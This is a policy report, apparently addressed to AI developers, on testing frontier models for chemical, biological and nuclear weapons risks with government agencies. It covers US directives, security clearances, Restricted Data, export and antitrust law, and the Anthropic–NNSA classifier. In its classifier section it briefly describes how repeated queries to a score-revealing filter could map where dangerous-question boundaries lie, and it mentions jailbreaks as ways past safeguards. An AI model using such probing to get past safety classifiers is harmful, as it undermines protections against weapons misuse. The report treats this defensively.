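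Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The section is worded as a replacement of the old memorandum, but the published text does not assign the old CBRN roles to anyone or mention such weapons. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, including the energy secretary and the directors of the FBI and CIA, but not the health secretary or the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI.

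Section 4(c) gives the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and help with vetting employees, all of which a CBRN programme would need.

The stated purpose of the partnerships, however, is to secure American AI technology. The memorandum singles out distillation attacks, in which a rival queries a model many times and trains its own model on the answers. A company that receives warnings about foreign spies could reasonably ask about terrorists too, and a willing official could interpret the section broadly enough to help. But the plain meaning of the text would support an official who refused.

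A classified annex to the memorandum was also due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The annex may assign CBRN work to particular agencies, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. A company with cleared staff should ask its government contacts whether the annex affects the company.

| Directive | What it says about testing for CBRN risks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Names lead agencies and sets deadlines | Rescinded |
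| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models with agencies that know these weapons | Still policy, but without deadlines |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Nothing; its benchmark covers cyber capabilities | In force |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Nothing in the published text | In force, with a secret annex |

Agencies therefore have a much weaker formal mandate to test models for CBRN risks than they did. CAISI can still rely on the commerce secretary's instructions and the Action Plan, and the NNSA on its general duty to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The two June directives neither require nor forbid such testing.

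Agencies can evidently test AI models without a presidential order. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude six months before Memorandum 25 existed, and CAISI published a chemistry test with Scale more than four months after Trump rescinded it. But Memorandum 25 named somebody who would be responsible if a test did not happen. Without it, a laboratory manager who has to choose between testing a chatbot and other work has a weaker argument for the chatbot. This will probably matter when money is short or when the few interested officials move to other jobs.

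### What followed the June directives

The visible follow-up has mostly concerned cybersecurity. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part in the voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The CIA's secret briefings for developers on China's AI work also fit NSPM-11's aim of protecting American technology better than they fit a CBRN programme.

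In September, the government agreed to hand over documents about the testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. None of these announcements and reports describes the partnerships that agencies had to form by 3 October. Agencies may have formed them without announcing them, and companies that joined may have promised not to disclose it.

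Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not on the list of signatories, so a developer's participation in one arrangement does not show whether it participates in the other.

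Five days later, one day after the deadline for the partnerships, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and they report to the president and the White House chief of staff. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries as members.

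The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for it to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it also used that meeting to commission a report from the president's science advisers, with biosecurity and "dual-use applications" as one of three subjects. This request for advice is the closest the public follow-up has come to weapons of mass destruction, but it does not put any agency in charge of testing.

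Participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among them, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of security breaches and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards).

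Developers may find it easier to reach the intelligence agencies now that the agencies' coordinator runs the government's AI task force, but the task force has no comparable advocate for biology. These reports list neither the health secretary nor the energy secretary as a member, and *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that the government's civilian cybersecurity agency is missing too. A month earlier, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) had urged Trump to restore the White House's biodefence capacity. Until that happens, a company with a biological question will have to find the right scientists through CAISI or approach a department itself.

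### Britain

Britain has placed its AI testers closer to its classified expertise. UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, whose advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". It also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess risks from frontier models, and would form a team with the Home Office to study how criminals misuse AI.

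The defence laboratory matters more for CBRN weapons than the Home Office team, which deals with crime in general, including images of child abuse. The laboratory's scientists at Porton Down have studied chemical and biological agents for generations, and in 2018 they identified the nerve agent that Russian officers had used against Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The Home Office team may still be useful, because the Home Office can direct a developer to the right part of the police or MI5.

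UK AISI, like CAISI, has obtained models through agreements with companies. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published findings on biology and other subjects. In a joint test, the company has to prepare the model only once. Joint testing also lets two groups of experts disagree, which is valuable when neither can show the public its evidence.

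An American developer might also want a British partner in case politics disrupts CAISI's work, since UK AISI could continue to test biological and chemical capabilities. It is a poor substitute in the nuclear field, because the 1958 agreement under which the two governments exchange nuclear weapons information does not entitle a company to carry secrets from one to the other. The British government has said little about the defence laboratory's role in individual tests, so a developer should find out whether its scientists write the questions, mark the answers or only advise.

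### The European Union and China

In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A code of practice that most leading developers signed in 2025 includes CBRN weapons among the risks they must assess. But national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and the Act gives companies no channel for consulting an intelligence service or a weapons laboratory, so they would have to go through a national government. France is an obvious candidate, because it has nuclear weapons and its prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps run the country's AI evaluation institute. Little is public about whether any developer has used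 that route for CBRN questions.

The Chinese state has more power over developers, and outsiders know much less about how it uses that power. Companies must register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose requirements deal largely with forbidden content. A 2017 law also requires organisations to help with the country's intelligence work. A government-backed AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, warns that models could make knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Very little is public about what developers and the security services or the army tell each other about this risk, and the framework does not establish whether Chinese weapons scientists test commercial models.

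### Terms to settle before signing

**Scope.** An agreement should name the weapons and models it covers, the agencies whose staff may take part and the purposes for which they may use what they learn. A purpose as broad as "national security testing" would let an agency test a model for biological risks and then use the same access to assess how useful the model would be in its own operations. Executive Order 14409 partly addresses this problem by subjecting government access to rules on use, as well as on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property.

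Many developers also sell to the government. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Such a company should keep testing and sales in separate contracts, especially because NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Otherwise a dispute over a sale could interrupt the safety work, and the company might hesitate to report an embarrassing test result to an important customer.

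**Unreleased and internal models.** Developers may use a model inside the company for months before release, and they never release some models. If the agreement ties testing to a release date, the agency will not see these models in time, although a thief or a dishonest employee could misuse them. Tying testing to capability is better. The company could promise to tell the agency whenever a model approaches one of the company's danger thresholds, whether or not it plans to release the model.

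The agreement also needs to specify which version the agency will test, whether it will run on the company's computers or the government's, and how long the agency will have. The 30 days in the executive order are enough for experts to red-team a model, but not for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Researchers would have to do such a trial on an earlier model or continue it after release, and the company should decide beforehand what it will do if a bad result arrives after release.

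The company wants to keep its trade secrets confidential, and the agency wants to do the same with its questions, which could otherwise end up in training data or show an attacker what the government worries about. American law helps the company by exempting trade secrets from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act and by letting a cooperative research agreement keep certain results private for up to five years.

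If an agency classifies what it finds out about the company's own model, the engineers who have to fix the fault may be unable to read about it. Both sides should agree in advance that every test will produce something uncleared engineers can use, even if it is only a list of subjects to block. Their agreement cannot override the law on Restricted Data.

**Publication.** A developer should not count on the agency to publish anything. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The developer therefore needs the right to disclose that a test took place, its date and subject, the model version tested, and whether the developer changed the model afterwards. The agency will want to check any such statement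 for secrets, and the agreement should limit how long that check can take, perhaps to two weeks.

The agency also needs protection, because "tested by the US government" sounds like approval even if the testers had only ten days and were worried by what they found. The agreement should let the agency publicly correct misleading statements without the company's permission.

Either side should be able to leave the agreement after a fixed notice period, such as 90 days. The agreement should settle who deletes copies of the model and records of the tests, and who remains responsible for a dangerous finding that the company has not yet addressed. The duty to protect secrets will continue after the agreement ends.

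The agreement needs a separate clause on reorganisation, because an agency can change a great deal while the agreement remains in force. A company could ask for the right to pause access if the agency moves to another department, loses its technical staff or starts to share results more widely. CAISI has changed enough since 2024 to make this precaution worthwhile.

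## Clearances, secure facilities and the law on sharing weapons information

Even after signing an agreement with an agency, a developer cannot receive classified information until the company and its staff have clearances. Both sides need rooms and computers approved for handling it. Several laws also restrict what a developer may do with its own dangerous findings, even if no agency has ever given it classified information. American rules matter most because most of the developers and the largest weapons laboratories are American.

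### How a company and its staff get cleared

In the United States, a company needs its own clearance before its employees may see classified information in their work for it. It cannot apply by itself and must be sponsored by a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. The sponsor has to show that the company needs classified information for a particular piece of work. In defence contracting, sponsors do this with a standard form in the contract documents, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*. The regulation also mentions agreements, so an agency willing to sponsor the company could probably use a testing agreement to show this need.

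The company must be organised under American law and located in the United States. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need clearances. The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. Foreign investment does not automatically disqualify a company. Several frontier developers have raised money from Gulf state investment funds and should expect questions about that money.

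An agency can instead request a limited clearance for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance". This would suit a developer that only wants to help a weapons laboratory test one model. But the clearance covers only the sponsoring agency's information, so a company sponsored by the Energy Department would need another clearance to hear a CIA briefing.

Nobody publishes a waiting time for company clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which processes them for the Pentagon, receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 percent as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*. A developer can therefore save time by hiring a security officer who has done the paperwork before.

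Each employee must then pass vetting, sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, warns that the rules on past drug use may exclude or discourage some AI experts, especially in Silicon Valley.

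A developer cannot request clearances for 50 researchers in case it needs them later. The industrial security rules in the eCFR require companies to request as few clearances as they can, and forbid them to build up "a cache of cleared employees".

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported these average waiting times for company employees in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
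|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The government's own figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 44 days for Secret cases and 57 for Top Secret in early 2026, counting only the investigation and leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. The longer totals are therefore a better basis for a developer's planning.

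An employee who applied for a Top Secret clearance when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have received it in about December, at the average speed. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Agencies decide separately whether someone with a Top Secret clearance can see Restricted Data or the most sensitive intelligence. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that getting a Top Secret clearance with access to such intelligence takes six months to more than a year.

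### Researchers who are not citizens

Under Executive Order 12968, only US citizens, not permanent residents, can receive an American security clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*. Investigators find it hard to check a person's past in another country, and some foreign citizens have legal duties to their own governments. The rule excludes many of the AI researchers working in America.

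There is one narrow exception, the Limited Access Authorization. STIG Viewer (2025), a website that republishes Pentagon security checklists, lists the conditions. The non-citizen must have a rare skill that the department urgently needs, and there must be no available citizen who has a clearance or could get one. The authorisation never covers Top Secret information, and the person cannot see any classified information until it is approved. A leading expert on one model's internal workings might qualify, but an agency would usually find it easier to ask the company for a citizen who knows almost as much.

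American law limits discrimination by citizenship in hiring, so a developer should not restrict its whole CBRN team to citizens merely as a precaution. It can restrict a job to citizens if the law requires it, as it does when the job needs a clearance. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

Britain is somewhat more flexible. Foreign nationals can sometimes get clearance, although departments reserve some posts for British citizens. The vetting service usually looks for about five years of UK residence for Security Check clearance and ten for Developed Vetting, the highest level.

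### Working through a small cleared core

Hersman expects the number of cleared people at AI companies to stay small, and suggests a core of cleared experts, with one-time read-ons for the most sensitive subjects. A sensible core would include the executive who decides on releases, the head of CBRN testing, an engineer who builds safeguards and a lawyer. If only security staff have clearances, the company can receive a warning, but the people who hear it won't know what to change in the model.

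To read a person on, an official confirms that they need the information, explains the special rules for handling it and has them sign a further agreement. The briefing follows, usually in a government building. When the work ends, the official "reads off" the person, who must still keep the information secret.

Most engineers will only see a tear line, such as the warning signs that the NNSA wrote for Anthropic. Hersman also recommends automatically lowering the classification of some material after a set time. Both methods help, but an engineer who receives a list of subjects to block without the reasons cannot easily tell dangerous questions from harmless ones. The safeguard may then block too many legitimate scientists or miss a rephrased question. The cleared core should therefore test the finished safeguard and tell the engineers which examples it gets wrong, as far as the agency permits.

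### Bringing AI experts into government

The government can also bring AI experts in to work on its side. The Institute for Law & AI examined three ways of hiring them for short periods:

- **Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments** let an agency share the cost of a salary with a university or nonprofit, but exclude companies.
- **Expert and consultant appointments** are open to company staff, who may not do work that regular employees already do.
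- **Schedule A appointments** allow a wider range of work, but the agency cannot share the cost with the expert's employer, and government pay is much lower than an AI company's.

Hiring by any of these routes routinely takes three to six months. Many company staff also have a conflict of interest because they own shares or stock options. An Anthropic engineer who helped the government test an OpenAI model might profit if the model did badly. The usual remedy is to sell the shares, which few people would do for a few weeks' work.

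The institute's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts whom the government vets in advance, trains together and calls up in a crisis. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) adopted a similar idea. It gave the government's personnel office until 3 October 2026 to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The office could meet that deadline without recruiting anyone. It might be quicker for agencies to keep already-cleared specialist contractors on retainer. The institute recommends this too, but doubts it would fill every gap.

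### Rooms, networks and computers

Officials discuss the most sensitive intelligence only in a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room that an agency has accredited. It has reinforced walls, alarms and soundproofing, and visitors leave their phones outside. Ordinary Secret documents need less protection, but a company needs government approval to store them, separate from its clearance. Employees of a newly cleared developer may therefore have to read Secret reports in another organisation's building. For San Francisco companies, the Livermore laboratory is about an hour's drive away.

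Secret messages travel on government networks that do not connect to the internet. A company without a terminal must send a cleared employee to collect each message. This works for a quarterly briefing but is too slow if an agency learns on a Friday evening that a group is using the company's model. The company can ask to share a nearby contractor's facility, or at least agree with the agency on a harmless phrase that means "come in today" when used in an ordinary phone call.

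Testing a model with secret questions also requires classified computers powerful enough to run it, and these are scarce. NSPM-11 ordered officials to draw up a plan by early September 2026 for high-security AI computing centres and a national security test range, but made the range conditional on funding from Congress.

One way to run a secret test is to move the model onto the government's machines. Cleared experts can then ask about actual weapons designs and compare the answers with secret records, as the NNSA did with Claude in 2024. Axios reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. For each new version, the company has to let a copy of its most valuable product leave its control, and may have to adapt it to unfamiliar hardware. Filters and account monitoring that run on the company's own servers may not move with the model,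 so the results may reflect the model alone better than the product people use. If something goes wrong, the engineers who understand the model may not have the clearance to examine the logs.

Alternatively, government experts can write unclassified questions, perhaps about harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps, and the company can run them on its usual machines. This is cheaper, and engineers can repeat the test with every new model. But the experts have to leave out the questions that would reveal most. Even individually harmless questions may become classified when combined, because the pattern shows what the government worries about. The model could also produce a secret answer on an unclassified computer, and the company might then have to hand over or wipe the machine.

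Developers can combine the two methods by generating thousands of answers on their own computers and delivering them to a secure room, where cleared experts mark them. The experts keep their notes in the room and send out only a score or a list of weak subjects. This works for a chatbot's written answers but is less suitable for a model that works as an agent over many steps, because the expert needs to respond to each step with a new secret instruction. For most developers, a reasonable balance would be frequent tests with unclassified questions and an occasional secret test of a major new model.

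### Restricted Data and what a model produces

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data includes data about nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. An answer that a model works out from public sources can also fall within the definition.

The Energy Department's regulation *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR) suggests which nuclear information is probably dangerous. It presumes that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are classified, and that basic physics, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. Before classifying something new, officials must consider how widely known it already is and whether it would help terrorists. They must not classify information if they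 have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, or in order to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment.

The regulation does not make clear whether an answer from a company's model is secret before officials have ruled on it. New information within the definition is presumed secret until the department's classification director decides. But if someone in the United States generated the information privately, without a government contract, only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify it, in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not include any details. A developer could argue that it is free to share its model's answer until one of those two officials classifies it, but it would be reckless to test that argument by publishing the answer. If the developer was testing the model under a government contract, this procedure might not apply.

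Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a developer faces a high chance of liability if its model assembles such information from public sources. Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written the article from public material and interviews. The government argued that it was dangerous to combine ideas that nobody had published together, which language models do routinely.

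The precedent is weaker than this suggests, because the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on the law. Criminal penalties require an intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. However, Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge largely assumed the second condition was met once the article looked dangerous. They add that a developer's own warnings about CBRN risks could count against it. The attorney general can also ask for a court order before anyone has broken the law, so a developer could lose months of sales without a conviction.

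A company that runs its own model can block a dangerous answer, and perhaps only the answer would be secret. If users could retrieve the same information from published weights, Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. The company could not recall copies already downloaded. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has a stronger reason to arrange for the model to be tested for nuclear weapons information before release.

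Developers will also find it hard to learn whether a model's answer is secret. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm whether suspected secrets in the open literature are accurate or classified, and a cautious expert would treat a model's answer the same way. The department's Office of Classification tries to answer questions about its policies within 60 days. A developer should write to ask how to submit a suspicious answer, without including the answer in the letter.

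### Export controls

Biological and chemical findings rarely become secret in this way, but export law can still restrict them. The Commerce Department controls many technologies with both civilian and military uses, including some know-how about pathogens and toxic chemicals. The State Department controls weapons technology, and the Energy Department controls the transfer of much nuclear technology abroad. Sending a controlled finding to UK AISI would count as an ordinary export.

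If a foreign national in California reads controlled technology on a colleague's screen, American law treats that as an export to the person's own country, known as a deemed export. The company may need a licence, depending on the technology and the country. Commerce Department rules treat permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum like citizens for this purpose, so sharing the technology with a green card holder does not require a deemed export licence, although a green card does not help the holder get a security clearance.

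Published information is generally exempt. If a model repeats a procedure from a journal, the company can usually show the answer to anyone it employs. It is harder to decide who may see the answer when the model supplies a correction or a combination of steps that testers cannot find in print, and these are the cases that worry testers most. A foreign researcher who typed the question may also have received the controlled answer before anyone could assess it.

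Companies have to decide for themselves which category an answer belongs to, although they can ask the Commerce Department for a ruling. Hersman says that many of these restrictions do not fit today's AI industry. Mistakes can bring civil or criminal penalties, which makes silence look safer than sharing. This problem is smaller when a company tells its own government, because giving a finding to American officials in the United States is not normally an export. A developer with a worrying result should therefore go to them first, and to foreign partners and colleagues afterwards.

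### Antitrust law and liability

If one developer finds that a simple trick gets past its biological safeguards, its rivals need to know. But American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and sharing findings can look like the start of one. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Hersman considers this a useful precedent and suggests that companies send anonymised findings to a separate body that combines them.

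The reasoning should also apply to a technical warning about biology, since it contains no price information. A developer takes less risk if it reports what it found and lets each competitor decide what to do. An agreement that nobody will release a model before spring, or that everyone will refuse the same customers, is much riskier, even if the motive is safety. The 2014 statement would not stop a private company from suing, and it does not mention CBRN findings.

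Liability can also make companies reluctant to look for problems. After an attack, victims might sue the developer for negligence, arguing that it could have foreseen the harm. A worrying test result or a record of an agency's warning would support their case. Avoiding tests is poor protection, however, because frontier developers have already published thresholds for this danger. A jury might judge a company more harshly if it knew what to test for and chose not to.

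Classified evidence makes a developer's legal position harder to predict. A developer that kept a model on sale because officials said in a secret briefing that the risk was low might be unable to tell the court. In a 2011 Supreme Court case over a cancelled stealth aircraft, state secrets prevented the contractors from presenting a defence, and the Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit. A company should at least ask the agency for an unclassified note giving the date and general subject of each briefing.

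### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has already dealt with similar fears in cybersecurity. It passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act after consulting companies and others about the legal protection they needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. The Act limits a company's liability for sharing information if the company follows the Act's rules. The government cannot release the material under the Freedom of Information Act, and the company keeps any legal privilege over it, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The Act also restricts how regulators may use the information and protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange it to deal with a cyber threat.

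These protections have become unreliable. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, after ten years. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 and then extended it to the end of September 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

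Banks, utilities and other industries want the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is the obstacle because he insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call (2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the Act lapses again, companies can still share information but without its protections, as was the case after the first expiry (Mondaq, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*).

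Even a permanent Act would do little for CBRN work, because it covers only "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures". An indicator describes a threat to a computer system, such as malicious software or a weakness that hackers exploit. A model that can fix a failed virology experiment poses no such threat. A company might argue that a jailbreak counts as an indicator because it defeats a technical control, but that argument would not obviously cover the biology in the model's answer. Hersman and others have therefore called for similar protection for findings about weapons.

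### An example: a worrying result in a mixed team

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model with a team of ten. Five are US citizens, two have green cards and three are on work visas. One of the citizens has a Secret clearance. During a test, the model corrects a procedure for working with a dangerous virus, and the correction seems to be new.

The test leader must first stop copies from spreading. Many companies automatically send test transcripts to shared dashboards and chat channels, so somebody must turn off this sharing and lock the file without deleting it. A virologist who is a citizen or permanent resident then searches the literature for the correction. If it has already been published, export law is unlikely to restrict it, although the company may still limit access because a clear summary could help an attacker. If the virologist cannot find it, the company should treat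 the correction as controlled until a lawyer or the Commerce Department decides otherwise.

| Team members | Published science | Unpublished detail under export control | Possible Restricted Data | An agency's secret reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen with a clearance | Yes | Yes | No further access without separate approval | Yes, with a need to know |
| Other citizens | Yes | Yes | No further access | No |
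| Permanent residents | Yes | Usually | No further access | No, except in rare cases |
| Visa holders | Yes | Only with any licence their country requires | No further access | No, except in rare cases |

Seven people can therefore keep working on the full transcript. The three visa holders can work from a general description, and may be the best people to build the new safeguard. If one of them ran the test, an unlicensed deemed export may already have happened. The company's lawyers should consider reporting it voluntarily, which usually reduces any penalty. Nobody should treat the researcher as a suspect for doing their job.

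The executive who decides on releases needs to know that the model may have crossed a threshold, but does not need the procedure. The company should contact CAISI the same day. Its first message should name the model, the field and the urgency, and ask how to send the rest. If the agency's answer is secret, the cleared employee can hear it in a government building and ask for a version that the other nine may read. The company can send UK AISI a general warning at once and the details after an export check. It can tell other developers about the type of weakness, but should not share the transcript or discuss launch dates. It should block the subject in the models people already use without waiting for any of these replies.

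If the answer had concerned the design of a nuclear weapon, the team would have had to stop reading. Citizenship would not have entitled anyone to read it, and even the employee with a Secret clearance would have needed separate approval for Restricted Data. In such a case, the company should disconnect the machine, list everyone who saw the answer and call the NNSA without describing the answer over the phone. Officials may take the machine and never tell the company whether the answer was correct.

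## Testing models with weapons experts and building safeguards from the results

The best-documented case of weapons experts testing a commercial AI model is the work of Anthropic and the NNSA. It began in April 2024 with secret tests of Claude and led, 16 months later, to a classifier, itself unclassified, that Anthropic runs on ordinary users' conversations. In biology and chemistry, government experts have instead mostly tried to defeat filters that the companies had already built.

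### Secret tests of Claude

The NNSA began with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. According to Anthropic, the Energy Department's laboratories also took part. Anthropic prepared the model through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs separate cloud computing centres for classified government work. NNSA staff then tested whether someone could misuse the model to develop a weapon. Wendin Smith, who led the agency's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, told Axios that testing AI for "nuclear or radiological risks" was a national security imperative.

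The pilot programme ran until February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Customers were already using Claude 3 Sonnet when the tests began, and had been using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about five months when Axios reported on the pilot. A dangerous finding would probably have come too late to delay either release, but it could still have led Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the month the pilot was due to end.

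Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, though it told Axios it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude ever gave the NNSA a useful answer about weapons, or whether the second model was more dangerous than the first. The classifier that followed is only weak evidence that the NNSA was worried, since a careful company might also build one after a reassuring result.

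### How secret knowledge became an unclassified tool

After a year of red-teaming, the two sides started to work on safeguards. As Anthropic describes it, the process had five steps:

1. NNSA staff used what they had learned from questioning Claude to write a list of risk indicators. These distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.
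2. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive.
3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
4. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds of similar ones, both concerning and benign, and ran them through the classifier.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes and the two sides repeated the cycle.

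The method works because people can apply a rule without knowing the reason for it. Anthropic's engineers needed to know which conversations to flag, but not which answers would have been correct. The NNSA kept the secrets, and the engineers received a list, some examples and judgements on whether each label was right.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The drawback was that the two sides developed the classifier without checking it together against real conversations.

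One judgement from the NNSA reveals almost nothing, but someone who could submit thousands of questions to a tool built this way and see each score might work out where the government draws the line between safe and dangerous questions. Developers should therefore hide the scores from users, and the NNSA should track the total number of examples it has labelled.

### What 96 percent accuracy means

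Anthropic reported that the classifier labelled 96.2 percent of the test prompts correctly. All of the errors were of one kind:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Benign prompts | 0% | 100% |

The announcement doesn't include the number of prompts of each kind, but the percentages allow a good estimate. If concerning prompts made up a share c of the test, the classifier missed 0.052 × c of all prompts. That must equal the total error rate of 0.038, so c is about 0.73. In a set of 300 prompts, roughly 220 would have been concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

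Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction p of benign conversations, the chance that it flags none out of n is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean result would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the probability of a clean result equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is 3.75 percent for 80 prompts. The true rate may be far lower, but this test alone cannot rule out a classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 27. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate discussions, but it soon flagged some in live use.

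The detection rate is also uncertain. With about 220 concerning prompts, a score of 94.8 percent is compatible with a true rate of 91 to 97 percent, and even that range assumes that the prompts resemble what real users write. Anthropic built both the classifier and the test from the NNSA's material, so if the NNSA overlooked a way of asking about weapons, both would probably miss it and the score would stay high. Axios reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it. If any prompts were used for both, the published figures are too favourable.

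### False alarms for every real catch

Very few people who talk to a chatbot are trying to build a nuclear weapon, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent conversations. The number of false alarms for each real catch is

f × (1 − b) / (s × b)

where b is the share of conversations that are concerning, s is the share of those that the classifier detects, and f is the share of benign conversations that it wrongly flags.

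Nobody has published b, the share of conversations that are concerning. If it is one in a million, and the detection rate of 94.8 percent applies to real users, then 100 out of 100 million conversations would be concerning and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The number of false alarms depends on f, the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a measured figure that can be compared with the nuclear test. An updated version of its system for blocking help with weapons raised the model's refusal rate by 0.38 percent. This is only a rough guide, because a refusal is not the same as a flag and the subject matter is different.

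| False-alarm rate | Basis | False alarms in 100 million conversations | False alarms per real catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | Upper limit from 80 benign prompts | 3,750,000 | about 40,000 |
| 0.38% | Extra refusals from Constitutional Classifiers | 380,000 | about 4,000 |
| 0.01% | Assumed | 10,000 | about 105 |
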